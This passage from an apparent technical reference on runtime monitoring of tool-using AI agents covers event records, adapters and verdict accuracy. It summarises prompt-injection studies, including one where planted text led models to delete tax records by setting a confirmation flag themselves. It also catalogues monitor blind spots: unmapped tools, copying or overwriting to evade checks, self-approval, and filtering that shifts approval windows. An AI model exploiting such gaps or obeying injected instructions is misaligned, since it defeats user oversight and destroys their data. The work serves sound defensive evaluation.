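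A monitor can also show which verdicts depend on a judge. Kekatos and colleagues use four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. A component that only estimates meaning can return the two "presumable" verdicts but cannot produce a definite violation on its own. An evaluator using this scheme can publish one violation rate that counts only definite violations and another that also counts presumable ones.

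### Splitting one clause into several monitors

A single sentence of policy can combine several classes of property. Kekatos and colleagues use the example of a rule that an aircraft flying under a protective medical marking must carry nothing outside its medical function. In their scenario, an agent obtains the marking, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. Each of these steps is permissible on its own, but while the amended list still has "cargo" in its structured field, its free text mentions ammunition.

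They divide the clause into three aspects. A temporal monitor tracks whether the aircraft has received the marking and still has it, a spatial monitor detects when the aircraft crosses the line, and a semantic component interprets the free text. All three receive the same events. The final verdict is the most serious one from any aspect, with a record of which aspects produced it. Crossing the line is not a violation in itself, so here the spatial monitor only determines when the clause applies.

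The spatial aspect needs its own monitor because of a limit on first-order logic, which also affects the approval rule. If a user approves deleting the folder `build`, the approval should cover every file inside it, at any depth. If the event record gives only each item's parent folder, a first-order formula can check any fixed number of levels up, but no single formula covers every depth. Kekatos and colleagues had the same problem with records that could travel through any chain of open communication channels, so their spatial monitor searches a graph of the channels. For the deletion rule, a small program could search the folders in the same way and pass the result to the monitor as an input.

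In tests, any one aspect alone let seven of nine attacks succeed. The best pair let three succeed, and all three together let none succeed when the system also blocked presumable violations. In a larger set of randomised scenarios, the best pair missed 27.7% of attacks, while the full combination again missed none. These results show that the aspects catch different violations, but they don't estimate performance against unfamiliar attacks, because the researchers designed the attacks around their own rules. The semantic component was only a list of cue words, which an attacker could avoid by paraphrasing.

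### General rules on recorded agent runs

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested the five general rules only on public records of past agent runs, drawn from AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge. AgentDojo contains attacks that plant malicious instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. STAC contains chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but do harm together. R-Judge contains agent records labelled safe or unsafe. The AgentDojo figures below come from runs of GPT-4o, an old model.

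| Records | Rules | Harmful cases flagged | Benign cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Five general rules | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | None in the collection |
| AgentDojo, all tasks | Five general rules | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| AgentDojo, banking | Approval before a transfer | 79.2% of successful attacks | 11 of 25 (44.0%) |
| AgentDojo, banking | Known payee before a transfer | 70.0% of successful attacks | 6 of 25 (24.0%) |
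| R-Judge | Five general rules | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

Temporal logic contributes little to the detection rates of about 70%. Approvals rarely appear in these records, so a rule that requires approval before a payment flags nearly every payment. The researchers acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts on AgentDojo. A rule written as a member of the second class can therefore work like one in the first when the records lack the necessary history.

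The benign flags also reflect the chosen definition of approval. An AgentDojo user states the whole task in one opening message, and the general rules do not count that message as approval. An agent that pays a bill at the user's request therefore breaks the rule. A safety evaluation that used this rule would count obedient behaviour as violations. Treating a request that names the payee as approval would remove some of these flags, although a judge might be needed to recognise the request.

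The researchers improved the banking rule in another way, by checking whether the payee had already appeared in the account data:

transfer(p) AND NOT ONCE known_payee(p)

They illustrate this with two runs that contain the same three calls: the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier from the transaction history. In the attack, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an email. The difference lies in the payee's history and is not visible in the last call alone.

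For GPT-4o, the new condition removed five of the eleven benign flags and lowered detection by nine percentage points. A successful attack was 1.8 times as likely as a benign run to set off the old rule and 2.9 times as likely to set off the new one. However, GPT-4o had only 25 benign runs, and its fall of 20 percentage points in benign flags was larger than the median fall of 8 points across 22 models. Adding a condition to the old rule could not have increased the number of flags. A similar rule for emails to unknown recipients reduced benign flags from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

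On R-Judge, the rules barely separated unsafe records from safe ones. Most of the harm there is in what the agent wrote, such as private information, misinformation or dangerous advice. No rule about the order of actions can detect that, so these cases need a judge.

### Why agreement between monitors does not validate a rule

The researchers checked the STAC result with four monitors: their own reference monitor, MonPoly, DejaVu and VeriMon. VeriMon is a version of MonPoly whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof of correctness. All four flagged the same 347 chains, which is good evidence that they evaluated the rule correctly. A shared programming error is unlikely to explain the agreement, because DejaVu uses a different method from the others.

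Agreement among the four monitors is not evidence that the rule was right, because all four received the same events and the same rule. In chain 395 of STAC, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls `confirm_for_deletion` and then deletes the entry. The rule treats the third call as an approval, so the deletion raises no alarm, although every chain in STAC is an attack. The tool's name does not establish that a user confirmed anything. Four monitors that apply the rule correctly will all accept this deletion, and they would all repeat an error in the mapping from tools to kinds of action.

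The same caution applies to rules drafted by language models. Kamath and colleagues found that leading models could translate written policies into Agent-C's language. But a monitor will apply a formula even if it is flawed. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) warns against accepting model-drafted rules at face value, because subtle flaws can undermine the guarantees that monitoring is supposed to provide.

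To test the rule itself, an evaluator needs traces labelled with verdicts by people who know what the written policy means. Small changes to a trace are especially informative. If the approval names `backup.tar` instead of `old.log`, the verdict on deleting `old.log` should change from satisfied to violated. If the agent reads an unrelated file between the approval and the deletion, the verdict should stay the same. The replay study ran 780 such checks on MonPoly, which passed them all. The researchers had written both the policies and the expected verdicts, so the checks confirmed that the operators worked as intended but did not test whether the policies were right.

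Compliant traces matter as much as violations when testing a monitor. Kekatos and colleagues' hand-written tests included an attack in which the agent opened a communication channel without permission, and the monitor correctly blocked it. They later generated random variants, including 33 in which the agent had permission, and the monitor blocked all 33. One part of the system stored the permission under the partner's name, while another looked it up by the type of destination. The original attack could not expose this mistake because it included no permission.

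## Choosing what the event record must contain

A correct rule still produces wrong verdicts if the event record leaves out a fact that the rule depends on. Suppose an adapter records that the user approved a deletion but not which file the approval covered. In one run, the user approves deleting `old.log` and the agent deletes it. In another, the user approves deleting `backup.tar` but the agent deletes `old.log`. Only the second run breaks the approval rule, yet both produce the same event record, an approval followed by the deletion of `old.log`. Any monitor that reads only this record must return the same verdict for both runs, so it gets one of them wrong.

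### The sufficiency condition

Ferrando states the general requirement. Let H be the set of traces that can occur in a given set-up, including runs still in progress. Let b(τ) be the correct answer for the trace τ, as someone who knew everything that happened would give it. The event record is obs(τ), as before. The observation is sufficient if, for any two traces τ and τ′ in H:

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

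In other words, two traces may look alike to the monitor only if the specification gives them the same answer.

A monitor is exact if it computes a function φ with φ(obs(τ)) = b(τ) for every trace τ in H. Such a function exists if and only if the observation is sufficient. For the "only if" direction, if such a φ exists and two traces τ and τ′ in H have obs(τ) = obs(τ′), then b(τ) = φ(obs(τ)) = φ(obs(τ′)) = b(τ′), as sufficiency requires.

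For the "if" half, suppose the condition holds. For each event record w that can occur, pick any trace τ with obs(τ) = w and define φ(w) to be b(τ). The condition guarantees that all traces with record w have the same answer, so φ(w) doesn't depend on which trace we pick. Therefore φ is well defined, and it is exact by construction.

The "if" half guarantees that a suitable function exists, but not that anyone can turn it into a practical program. The "only if" half is more useful to an evaluator, because a single pair of traces like the two with `old.log` rules out every monitor that reads the same event record, including a language model acting as judge.

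The condition involves obs, b and H, and a change to any of them can break it. An evaluator who asks only whether the agent has broken the rule so far does not need to know whether the run is over, but one who wants to tell "satisfied" from "undecided" needs the event record to include an event that marks the end of the run. A log of calls to the deletion tool is sufficient as long as the agent has no other way to delete things. If a new harness adds a command line, H changes and the log is no longer sufficient, even if the adapter handles the deletion tool exactly as before.

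A new adapter always means a new obs, and a new harness usually means a new H, so the evaluator has to check the condition for every adapter. Ferrando's software checks that a monitor's configuration is well formed but leaves sufficiency to human review. A reviewer can look for a counterexample by taking a trace, changing one fact that alters the correct answer, and checking whether the event record stays the same. Tests of the adapter's code can automate part of this review.

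If the record is insufficient, a monitor that guards a live system can block every ambiguous request, although this also blocks some safe ones. In an evaluation, the same policy would count compliant runs as violations, so it is better to return "undecided" for ambiguous runs and repair the record.

A sufficient record can still omit a lot of data. For example, if a trusted program has checked the user's credentials, the monitor needs only the yes-or-no answer, not the credentials. Omitting them protects private data, but the monitor's verdict then depends on that answer being right. In one of Ferrando's tests, a monitor received a yes-or-no label for whether a report contained a secret. In one run the label was deliberately wrong, and the monitor let the secret through. A second monitor, which read the report's text, blocked it.

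### Lost task identifiers and unobserved channels

Ferrando also tested what happens when an event record loses information about approvals. The test system was a scripted workflow for handling security incidents, built with LangGraph, a framework for agent software. It could send a report about an incident only after someone had approved a report for that same incident. The approval happened inside LangGraph, while the report went out through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents call external tools.

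Seven scripted sequences contained eight requests to send a report, of which six were unsafe and two were legitimate. Ferrando ran them with three different event records:

| Events the approval monitor received | Unsafe requests let through | Legitimate requests blocked | Total blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph and MCP, with incident identifiers | 0 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 6 of 8 |
| LangGraph and MCP, without identifiers | 1 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 5 of 8 |
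| MCP only, with incident identifiers | 0 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 8 of 8 |

Without identifiers, the monitor let through a report on incident B because someone had approved a report on incident A. An approval and a report for the same incident produce the same event record, so the two traces are a counterexample to the sufficiency condition. When the record contained only MCP events, the monitor received no approvals, so it blocked both legitimate reports.

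An evaluator who counted blocked requests as violations would report a rate of 75%, 63% or 100% for the same eight requests. The requests were scripted to expose these failures, so the test does not measure how often they happen in practice. It does show that the error can go in either direction, so an evaluator cannot assume that a poor event record only makes the results more cautious.

Kekatos and colleagues found a similar gap inside a single system. Their agent was not allowed to put casualty records in certain locations, but three of its tools could place a record without triggering the location check. One of them copied records, so an agent that could not send a record to a forbidden location could copy it there instead. The researchers discovered each of these tools through a separate accident. The deletion rule is open to the same problem, since overwriting a file with an empty one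 destroys its contents without calling a deletion tool.

### Steps and clock time

Leaving out irrelevant events is harmless for the plain approval rule. ONCE approved(o) depends only on whether an approval came earlier, so removing unrelated events in between cannot change the result. The researchers who replayed STAC's attack chains could therefore discard every call that was neither a risky action nor an approval.

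Filtering is not harmless if the rule counts steps. Ferrando's incident monitor allowed a repair only if an approval was at most six steps old. Each attempted tool call counted as one step, and so did each successful completion. Suppose the deletion rule had the same limit:

| Event | Step in the full record | Step after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| The user's approval of `backup.tar` arrives | 1 | 1 |
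| The agent starts a disk check | 2 | – |
| The disk check finishes | 3 | – |
| The agent starts listing files | 4 | 2 |
| The listing finishes | 5 | 3 |
| The agent starts writing a summary | 6 | 4 |
| The summary is complete | 7 | 5 |
| The agent tries to delete `backup.tar` | 8 | 6 |

In the full record, the approval is 8 − 1 = 7 steps old, so the deletion is a violation. If the adapter drops the disk check because the check changes nothing, the approval appears to be 6 − 1 = 5 steps old and the verdict becomes "satisfied", even though the agent did the same thing.

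A single call can make several facts true at once, as when deleting a folder destroys three files. If an adapter splits that call into three successive deletions, every earlier approval looks two steps older than it should. Kekatos and colleagues therefore put all the facts from one call at the same point in time. They warn that a mistake here causes no visible failure, because the monitor keeps running with distorted time limits.

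A limit in clock time avoids both problems as long as the adapter preserves the original timestamps. One policy in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* allows a building's compressor to start only if a damper opened within the previous three hours. The monitor reported a violation when the damper had opened four hours earlier, and dropping unrelated events from the log would not have changed that interval.

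Clock limits, such as the hourly limit on deletions, still depend on how fast the test set-up runs. A third option is to count only events that the rule names. For example, an approval could expire after the user's next three messages. Every adapter has to deliver those messages anyway, so neither the machine's speed nor the filtering of other events affects the count.

### What agent benchmarks record

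The replay study also audited its three collections of agent runs to find out which facts a monitor could obtain from them. The AgentDojo figures again come from GPT-4o's runs.

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0 of 6,899 runs | 6 of 483 chains | 2 of 571 records |
| Identity of the recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Identity of the object | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
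| Real timestamps | None | None | None |
| Changes of state | None | None | None |
| Whether an action is reversible | None | None | None |

The low percentages for recipients and objects may overstate the problem, since some runs involve no payment or no particular object. The missing timestamps are a more definite problem. All three collections preserve only the order of the calls, so nobody can use them to test whether an approval has expired or an agent has exceeded an hourly limit.

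The audit first looked for approvals in tool names. This could have missed approvals that users gave in conversation, so the audit also searched STAC's user messages. A loose keyword search found approving language in 70 of the 483 chains, and a stricter one found it in 39. The approval came before the harmful step, and so could have authorised it, in only three chains.

No search could find approvals in AgentDojo runs, because the opening message is the user's only turn. As the researchers use the term, an approval requires the agent to propose an action, another party to reply, and the agent to act on the reply. Nobody can reply in a single-turn test, so a field for approvals would stay empty in every run.

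The broader definition in this reference reduces the problem because it accepts an opening request that names the object, but it does not help with objects the agent comes across later. When GPT-5.6 Sol could not find the three virtual machines it was supposed to delete, it could have asked about the other three. A single-turn version of that task would have removed this option, so it could show whether the agent refrains from deleting the wrong machines, but not whether it would ask and then respect the answer.

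The researchers ran the same search on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent converses with a simulated user, who sends about seven messages per run on average. Its policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. In 1,039 of 1,980 runs (52.5%), the user gives permission before a change of state, each time after an agent message with no tool call. None of tau-bench's 26 tools is an approval tool, so an adapter can find these approvals only by interpreting what the user wrote.

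The share also depends on the agent. In the benchmark's airline tasks, it was 58.0% for GPT-4o and 46.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An adapter that works on one model's logs may therefore have processed fewer examples of approval than it will need to handle in another's. Tau-bench has no labelled attacks, so it cannot replace the other collections. The researchers conclude that the most useful addition would be a benchmark with tau-bench's conversations and AgentDojo's attack labels.

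### Twelve fields and their uses

To make such rules testable, the replay study proposes twelve fields for each event. The table applies them to deletions and payments.

| Field | Content | Properties that need it |
|---|---|---|
| `tool` | The name of the tool | None of the general rules, but it lets an evaluator check how the adapter classified a call |
| `action` | The kind of action, such as destroying or paying | Every rule about a kind of action |
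| `object` | The file, machine or record affected | Approval of a specific object |
| `recipient` | The payee or addressee | Payment only to known payees; no private data to outsiders |
| `actor` | The user, the agent or another party | Approval by someone other than the agent |
| `approval_id` | The approval behind an action | Approvals that cover one particular action |
| `timestamp` | The clock time | Expiry of approvals; hourly limits |
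| `session_id` | The task or conversation | Separation of tasks; whether a contact existed before the session |
| `source` | The origin of a value, such as an account lookup or an email | Rules about where a payee's details came from |
| `trust_domain` | The level of trust in that origin | The same rules, when outsiders can write to some of the sources |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | The object's condition before and after | Whether the action had an effect; rules that depend on the current state, such as a lock |

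Few specifications need all twelve fields. Under the sufficiency condition, a specification needs a field if removing it would give two traces the same event record when they need different verdicts. The plain approval rule needs `action`, `object`, `actor` and the order of events, plus `session_id` if the monitor receives several tasks together. Without `actor`, for example, a deletion approved by the agent itself would look the same as one approved by a user.

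A field is useful only if the monitor reads it. Kekatos and colleagues had always included the actor in their event format, but they didn't use it in their rules until they had to close the self-approval loophole.

The fields `source` and `trust_domain` matter because text an attacker can write is not evidence of approval or origin, however official it looks. A monitor therefore needs a record of which system supplied a value and whether anyone outside that system could have altered it.

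The list has no status field to distinguish an attempted action from a completed one, which Ferrando treats as separate events. If the sandbox blocks an agent's attempt to delete `backup.tar`, the agent has shown that it is willing to delete the file, but the user has lost nothing. An evaluator may want to count attempts or completed deletions, and the two rates can differ widely between a strict sandbox and a permissive one. Comparing `state_before` with `state_after` can reveal whether anything changed, but a status field would be simpler. The list also has no field for message text, which a judge would need to recognise an approval in conversation or a harmful answer.

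The researchers argue that recording the fields adds little overhead because the harness has all the information when the agent calls a tool. This is plausible for most fields. In Ferrando's measurements, writing an audit log added less than a tenth of a millisecond per operation. However, `state_after` does not exist until the call has finished, and saving the state of a whole file system around every command could add a lot of overhead. For the deletion rule, recording whether the affected object still exists and whether a backup exists would be enough.

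### Inspect's logs

Inspect, an evaluation harness from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), already records much of this. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, a tool event contains the tool's name, its arguments, its result, any error, and the call's start and finish times. It therefore supplies the `tool` and `timestamp` fields and the missing status. An approval event contains the call under review, the approver's name and the decision, so an adapter can link the approval to the exact action.

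According to UK AISI's *Tool Approval*, an evaluator using Inspect can have a person approve or reject every tool call with the option `--approval human`. This makes approvals possible even in a task with a single user message. Inspect also has an automatic approver, so the adapter has to keep the approver's name to distinguish automatic approvals from a person's decisions.

Inspect's events have no dedicated fields for the kind of action, the object, the recipient or the trustworthiness of a source, so the adapter has to infer these from the tool's name and arguments. Inspect logs changes to its own task state and data store, but a deletion in the sandbox may appear only as the text of a command. Sandbox events also cut off a file's contents after 100 lines. If the agent writes a 150-line script that deletes `backup.tar` on line 140, an adapter that reads only these events will miss that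 command.

The logs also change often. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists eleven releases between 6 and 31 October 2026, and several of them affected what a monitor would receive:

- Version 0.3.283 began to record certain tool calls by external agents, which reach Inspect's tools through a bridge, as tool events.
- Version 0.3.284 fixed a fault that altered logged model inputs and outputs when an agent later edited a message.
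- Version 0.3.286 stopped Inspect from dropping some sandbox events, and stopped agents' commands from bypassing the transcript.

Suppose an external agent deletes files through a bridged tool, and an adapter reads only tool events. After the upgrade to Inspect 0.3.283, the measured number of deletions could rise even if the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. Evaluators should therefore store the Inspect version with each result.

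The file format can change as well. UK AISI's *Log Files* recommends reading logs through Inspect's Python interface, which handles both of Inspect's file types, instead of parsing the files directly. Inspect 0.3.206 introduced a condensed format that stores repeated messages once, and users of Inspect's transcript analysis tool had to upgrade it to read the new logs. An adapter that parsed the raw files could also have failed when the format changed.

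Older logs may lack newer fields. According to UK AISI's *Log Dataframes*, Inspect fills a missing field with an empty value, or reports an error if the reader has marked the field as required. The error is safer for any field that affects a verdict. Kekatos and colleagues, for example, treat a condition about a missing item as false, so under the approval rule a missing approval would produce a false violation and a deletion with no recorded object would go unnoticed.

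### OpenTelemetry's conventions

Harnesses other than Inspect have their own log formats, so a shared standard would reduce the number of adapters needed. The main candidate is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. It represents each operation, such as a call to a model, as a span with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines common names for the details of model calls, and a companion document covers agents.

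These conventions supply some of the twelve fields. They define a type of span for tool execution, which includes the tool's name. The monitoring company Axiom lists identifiers for the agent and the conversation, which could serve as `actor` and `session_id`, but programs need to include them only "when available". An adapter that depends on either identifier therefore has to check that it is present.

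The conventions are also unsettled, and in May 2026 they still had the status "Development". Greptime (2026), a database company, found changes to the generative AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider and reorganised the chat history, 1.38 added details of tool calls, and 1.39 added conventions for MCP. None of the changes Greptime lists adds a way to record approvals or an object's state before and after an action.

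Two programs described as following the conventions may use different names. By default, a program that already used version 1.36 or earlier keeps doing so. It switches to the latest experimental version only if its operator changes a setting, and it then stops producing the old names. An adapter that reads only the new provider field, `gen_ai.provider.name`, will therefore find no provider in the logs of a program that still writes `gen_ai.system`.

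## Building an adapter and testing it

A mistake in an adapter can change the measured violation rate even if the specification and the agent stay the same, so the evaluator has to test the adapter separately from the specification.

### Mapping tools and approvals to events

Building an adapter starts with listing every action the agent can take in the harness and the event each action should produce. For example, a coding agent might have a deletion tool and a command line, in a harness that asks the user before risky actions. The adapter turns a call to the deletion tool into a destructive action on the named file, and a click on "approve" into the user's approval of that file. Command-line actions are harder to translate, because direct commands, scripts and overwriting can all destroy a file. Comparing the sandbox's contents before and after each command catches all of these.

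The tools' own labels cannot replace this list. MCP lets a tool's provider mark it as destructive or non-destructive. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) collected the labels of 98,291 tools from the official MCP registry. Only 12.9% had a usable label of this kind, and 3.1% declared a destructive operation. The protocol treats an unlabelled tool as destructive, so an adapter that followed this default would record many harmless calls as destructive.

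Searching for telltale words doesn't work well either. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, wrote a program that looked for destructive tools by their verbs, labels and descriptions. Their definition of "destructive" also covers sending messages, moving money and running arbitrary commands. In 40 code repositories whose tools they listed in full, the program missed 83% of the destructive ones. Language models that read the source code came closer to human judgement, matching it on 51 of 56 tools. In all five disagreements, the models labelled an action destructive that people considered reversible or harmless. The deletion rule depends on reversibility, so a person should check that part of the mapping.

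Approvals need the same care. Some tools run only if the call includes `confirm=true`, but the model can set this flag itself. Yao and colleagues planted an instruction to delete a user's tax records in text that the agent would read. In one version, the instruction did not mention the flag. Models that tried to obey it set the flag and deleted the records in 127 of 169 attempts. An adapter that maps `confirm=true` to an approval would record all 127 deletions as approved.

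A tool that prompts the user for confirmation may still run without an answer. Of 168 tools that by default prompt the user before a destructive action, 130 still run if the application cannot show the prompt. The adapter must therefore record the user's actual answer.

### AgenticRV's three adapters

Ferrando's software, AgenticRV, has ready-made adapters for LangGraph, MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to delegate tasks to one another. The LangGraph adapter receives notifications as steps start and finish, and it can hold a tool call until the monitors return their results. The other two wrap the client programs that an agent uses to call MCP tools or contact other agents.

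An adapter records no event for anything that bypasses these connection points. In Ferrando's demonstration with a language model, the application contacted the model over a plain web connection, so the LangGraph adapter recorded no model calls. The A2A adapter receives a remote agent's messages and status updates but not its internal tool calls. If a coding agent asks a remote agent to tidy a folder, the deletion rule will miss anything the remote agent deletes unless someone monitors that agent too.

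An evaluator can reuse the adapters and the code that connects a particular monitor. Each application still needs its own rules, trusted sources of approval, choice of fields and translation into the monitor's input. For the incident-response workflow, Ferrando selected 17 fields to pass to the temporal monitor and excluded four that contained raw data. The translation took 57 lines of code, plus a 15-line helper that classified reports. Another 76 lines connected the monitor, a temporal-logic tool called Reelay. A new rule that uses existing fields needs no change to the adapter, but a rule about something the adapter does not observe may require changing it.

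The overhead is small. Running a one-step LangGraph workflow took 0.22 milliseconds without AgenticRV, 0.92 with the adapter, and 1.33 with the adapter and one monitor. A guarded tool call took 0.57 milliseconds with one monitor and 1.17 with eight. With one monitor, 1,000 tool calls would therefore take about 0.6 seconds, which is negligible in a run where each model call takes seconds. However, the monitors in this benchmark returned an answer immediately without doing any real checking, and a language model acting as judge would add far more time than the adapter does.

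### Missing inputs and missing events

The adapter should not start if it has no source for an input that the specification needs. Volocopter's Event Factory checked this once, before the first event. For an agent, the adapter should also compare the harness's current list of tools with the mapping and stop if any tool is missing from the mapping. Otherwise a new tool produces no events, and violations involving it go undetected. In the replay study, most of the 136 STAC attacks that went undetected ended in an action that the mapping did not assign to any kind, such as a calendar change.

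Events can also disappear during a run. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent false all-clear" for cases where a monitor reports compliance because its evidence appears complete, although a violation has occurred. To prevent this, each source numbers its events. If the monitor receives events 41 and 43, the gap shows that event 42 exists but has not arrived. Losing the last event leaves no such gap, so each source also regularly sends the highest number it has used. If these messages stop, a timeout marks the source as unavailable.

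The researchers tested these mechanisms on a simulated swarm of four surveillance drones. Without the check for gaps, the monitor gave one silent false all-clear after a lost message. Without the timeout, it gave two when a drone's signal was jammed, and with both mechanisms it gave none. In another test, leaving out the regular messages reduced data traffic by less than 7% but caused 25 silent false all-clears in 72 checks.

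The harness should number events before the adapter receives them, because lost events can go unnoticed if the adapter assigns the numbers. This happened in one experiment with a similar intermediate program, which numbered the drones' events and then failed before forwarding all of them. Its replacement began a new sequence, so the loss went undetected for the rest of the mission. For a stored log, a closing event with the total count can replace the regular messages. A log is incomplete if it lacks that event or has fewer events than the total.

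In the drone tests, missing events could hide a violation but not create one. Under the deletion rule they can also create one, because the missing event might be the approval. AgenticRV marks a monitor as out of step after a delivery gap, so that the monitor does not continue from outdated information. *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) offers a more precise method, which treats the gap as the set of all events that could have occurred in it and carries that uncertainty through the specification.

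For example, suppose the user approved `old.log` before the gap and the agent deleted it afterwards. If approvals are permanent, this deletion is compliant whatever happened during the gap. A deletion of `backup.tar` with no recorded approval is undecided, because the user may have approved it during the gap. Unless the agent had already broken the rule before the gap, the whole run is also undecided, because the gap could hide another, unapproved deletion.

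### Replayed logs and inserted violations

Once the adapter runs, the evaluator replays stored logs for which people have already established the correct verdicts. The logs must be in the harness's original format, because a test that begins with the event record skips the adapter. The evaluator should check the events as well as the final verdict, because if the adapter misses both an approval and the deletion it covers, the verdict on that run will still be correct.

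Past agents may never have tried some ways of deleting a file, so the evaluator also needs to insert violations. A short script can take the agent's place in the harness and delete a test file by each route on the list, once with approval and once without. The evaluator can then inspect the sandbox to confirm independently whether each deletion happened. Ferrando similarly checked blocked and completed actions against a separate ledger instead of trusting the monitor's verdicts.

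Inserted cases test only the properties that they vary. Yao and colleagues edited 20 real tools so that each had a known type of confirmation, left four others unchanged and wrote 30 artificial servers. Two language models identified the type of confirmation correctly in all 54 cases. These cases did not test whether the models could recognise destructive tools, and the same models had disagreed about whether a tool was destructive for 11% of the tools in the main sample.

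The evaluator should trace each inserted violation through to the published count. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a food-ordering agent whose developers used a language model to judge its conversations. The judge noted a possible defect in 125 of 220 test conversations, but a separate program made the pass-or-fail decision, and it passed all 220. That program responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, and nobody had connected it to the judge. Inserting one violation that the judge was known to recognise would have exposed the missing connection.

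### What 5,910 matching verdicts establish

Ferrando also compared Reelay with a separate program that evaluated the same rule. Besides the six-step limit on approvals described earlier, the rule required a checkpoint, a saved copy of the system's state, at most three steps old before any repair. It also prohibited reports that contained secrets. Ferrando reduced the workflow to six kinds of event and generated every sequence of one to four events:

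6 + 6² + 6³ + 6⁴ = 1,554 sequences.

The two programs gave a verdict after every event, so a sequence of four events provided four comparisons:

(6 × 1) + (36 × 2) + (216 × 3) + (1,296 × 4) = 5,910 comparisons.

There was no mismatch. But the first event in a four-event sequence is only three steps before the last, so neither time limit can expire. Ferrando therefore tested 35 more cases, with approvals one to eight steps old and checkpoints one to five steps old. Reelay allowed the repair exactly when both were recent enough.

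These checks are good evidence that Reelay applied this rule correctly to short histories. The sequences consisted of ready-made symbols such as "approval complete", so the checks do not test the adapter. If the adapter produced that symbol when a user rejected a request, all 5,910 comparisons would still match.

Another 179 tests covered the adapters and the surrounding software, and all passed. In one, an MCP client requested `delete_records`, and the adapter blocked the call before it reached the server's function. The MCP and A2A examples ran within one process or over a simulated connection, so they are weak evidence of how the adapters would work with remote services. Ferrando's experiments also processed only one request at a time. An evaluator whose agent works on several tasks at once would need more tests for events that arrive in an unexpected order or belong to another task.

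### Comparing two adapters on the same run

When an evaluator replaces an adapter, the old and new versions should process the same run. Separate runs would mix differences between the adapters with differences in what the agent did. A small program can pair events from the same tool call, then list every event that only one adapter produced and every pair whose fields differ. If only the new adapter reports that `backup.tar` was deleted, a person can look in the raw log for the command responsible.

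Two adapters can share a mistake, so agreement between them does not replace the tests with known answers. Comparing only the total number of violations is an even weaker check, because a missed violation in one run can cancel out a false one in another. The replay study shows how much a total can leave out.

### How text matching changed published results

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* searched tools' names for text fragments to classify them by kind of action. The fragment `ack` was meant to match acknowledgements, which counted as approvals, but it also matched "slack", so `invite_user_to_slack` and `remove_user_from_slack` counted as approvals too. Agents made 595 such calls in AgentDojo's Slack tasks, and each call suppressed every later alarm in its run. The fragment `authorize` caused a similar error with `list_authorized_personnel`, which only looks up information.

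The researchers first corrected the approvals, then found that `transaction` matched tools such as `get_most_recent_transactions`, so reading an account's history counted as a payment.

| Version of the mapping | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.6% | 31.7% |
| Approvals corrected | 70.2% | 32.5% |
| Payments corrected as well | 70.1% | 29.3% |

The logical formulas and the recorded runs were the same in all three versions. The first correction added about 165 attacks to the total. The second barely changed the detection figure, so an evaluator who tracked only that figure would have missed an error that affected benign runs. Comparing individual events would have shown every account lookup that had been counted as a payment.

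To measure the remaining errors, the researchers labelled 54 tool names by hand without looking at the detection results. Text matching made 30 assignments to a kind of action, of which 27 were correct, a precision of 0.90. The hand labels contained 32 assignments, so it found 27 of 32, a recall of 0.84. The researchers then reran the AgentDojo records with three alternatives to the published mapping:

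| Mapping | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Hand labels replace text matches for the 54 tools | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Hand labels added to the text matches | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Tools that match several kinds ignored | 69.0% | 26.0% |

With the hand labels, the rule flagged more attacks but also far more benign runs. The extra benign flags arise because AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals. An evaluator who minimised benign flags would have chosen the mapping that ignores ambiguous tools. Labelled events are a better basis for choosing a mapping than the results it produces, because a mistake in the mapping can hide a problem in the rule.

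### Correcting the violation rate

Suppose an agent breaks the deletion rule in 10% of runs, and the monitoring set-up wrongly flags 1% of compliant runs. With the old adapter, it catches 84% of the violating runs. With a new one, it catches 95%. The evaluator would then expect these measured rates:

Old adapter: 0.84 × 10% + 0.01 × 90% = 9.3%.

New adapter: 0.95 × 10% + 0.01 × 90% = 10.4%.

The whole rise of 1.1 percentage points comes from the adapter, though it makes the agent look worse. With 10,000 runs through each adapter, the rise would be about 2.6 standard errors, so a significance test would not reveal that the adapter caused it.

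The formula given earlier for errors by a judge, r = (m + c − 1) / (s + c − 1), also corrects a rate m measured through an adapter. It is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Here the sensitivity s is 0.84 or 0.95, and the specificity c is 0.99:

Old adapter: (0.093 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.84 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.083 / 0.83 = 10%.

New adapter: (0.104 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.094 / 0.94 = 10%.

The replay study's recall of 0.84 could not serve as s in this formula because it was calculated over tool names, not whole runs. A missed tool might appear in half of the violating runs or in none.

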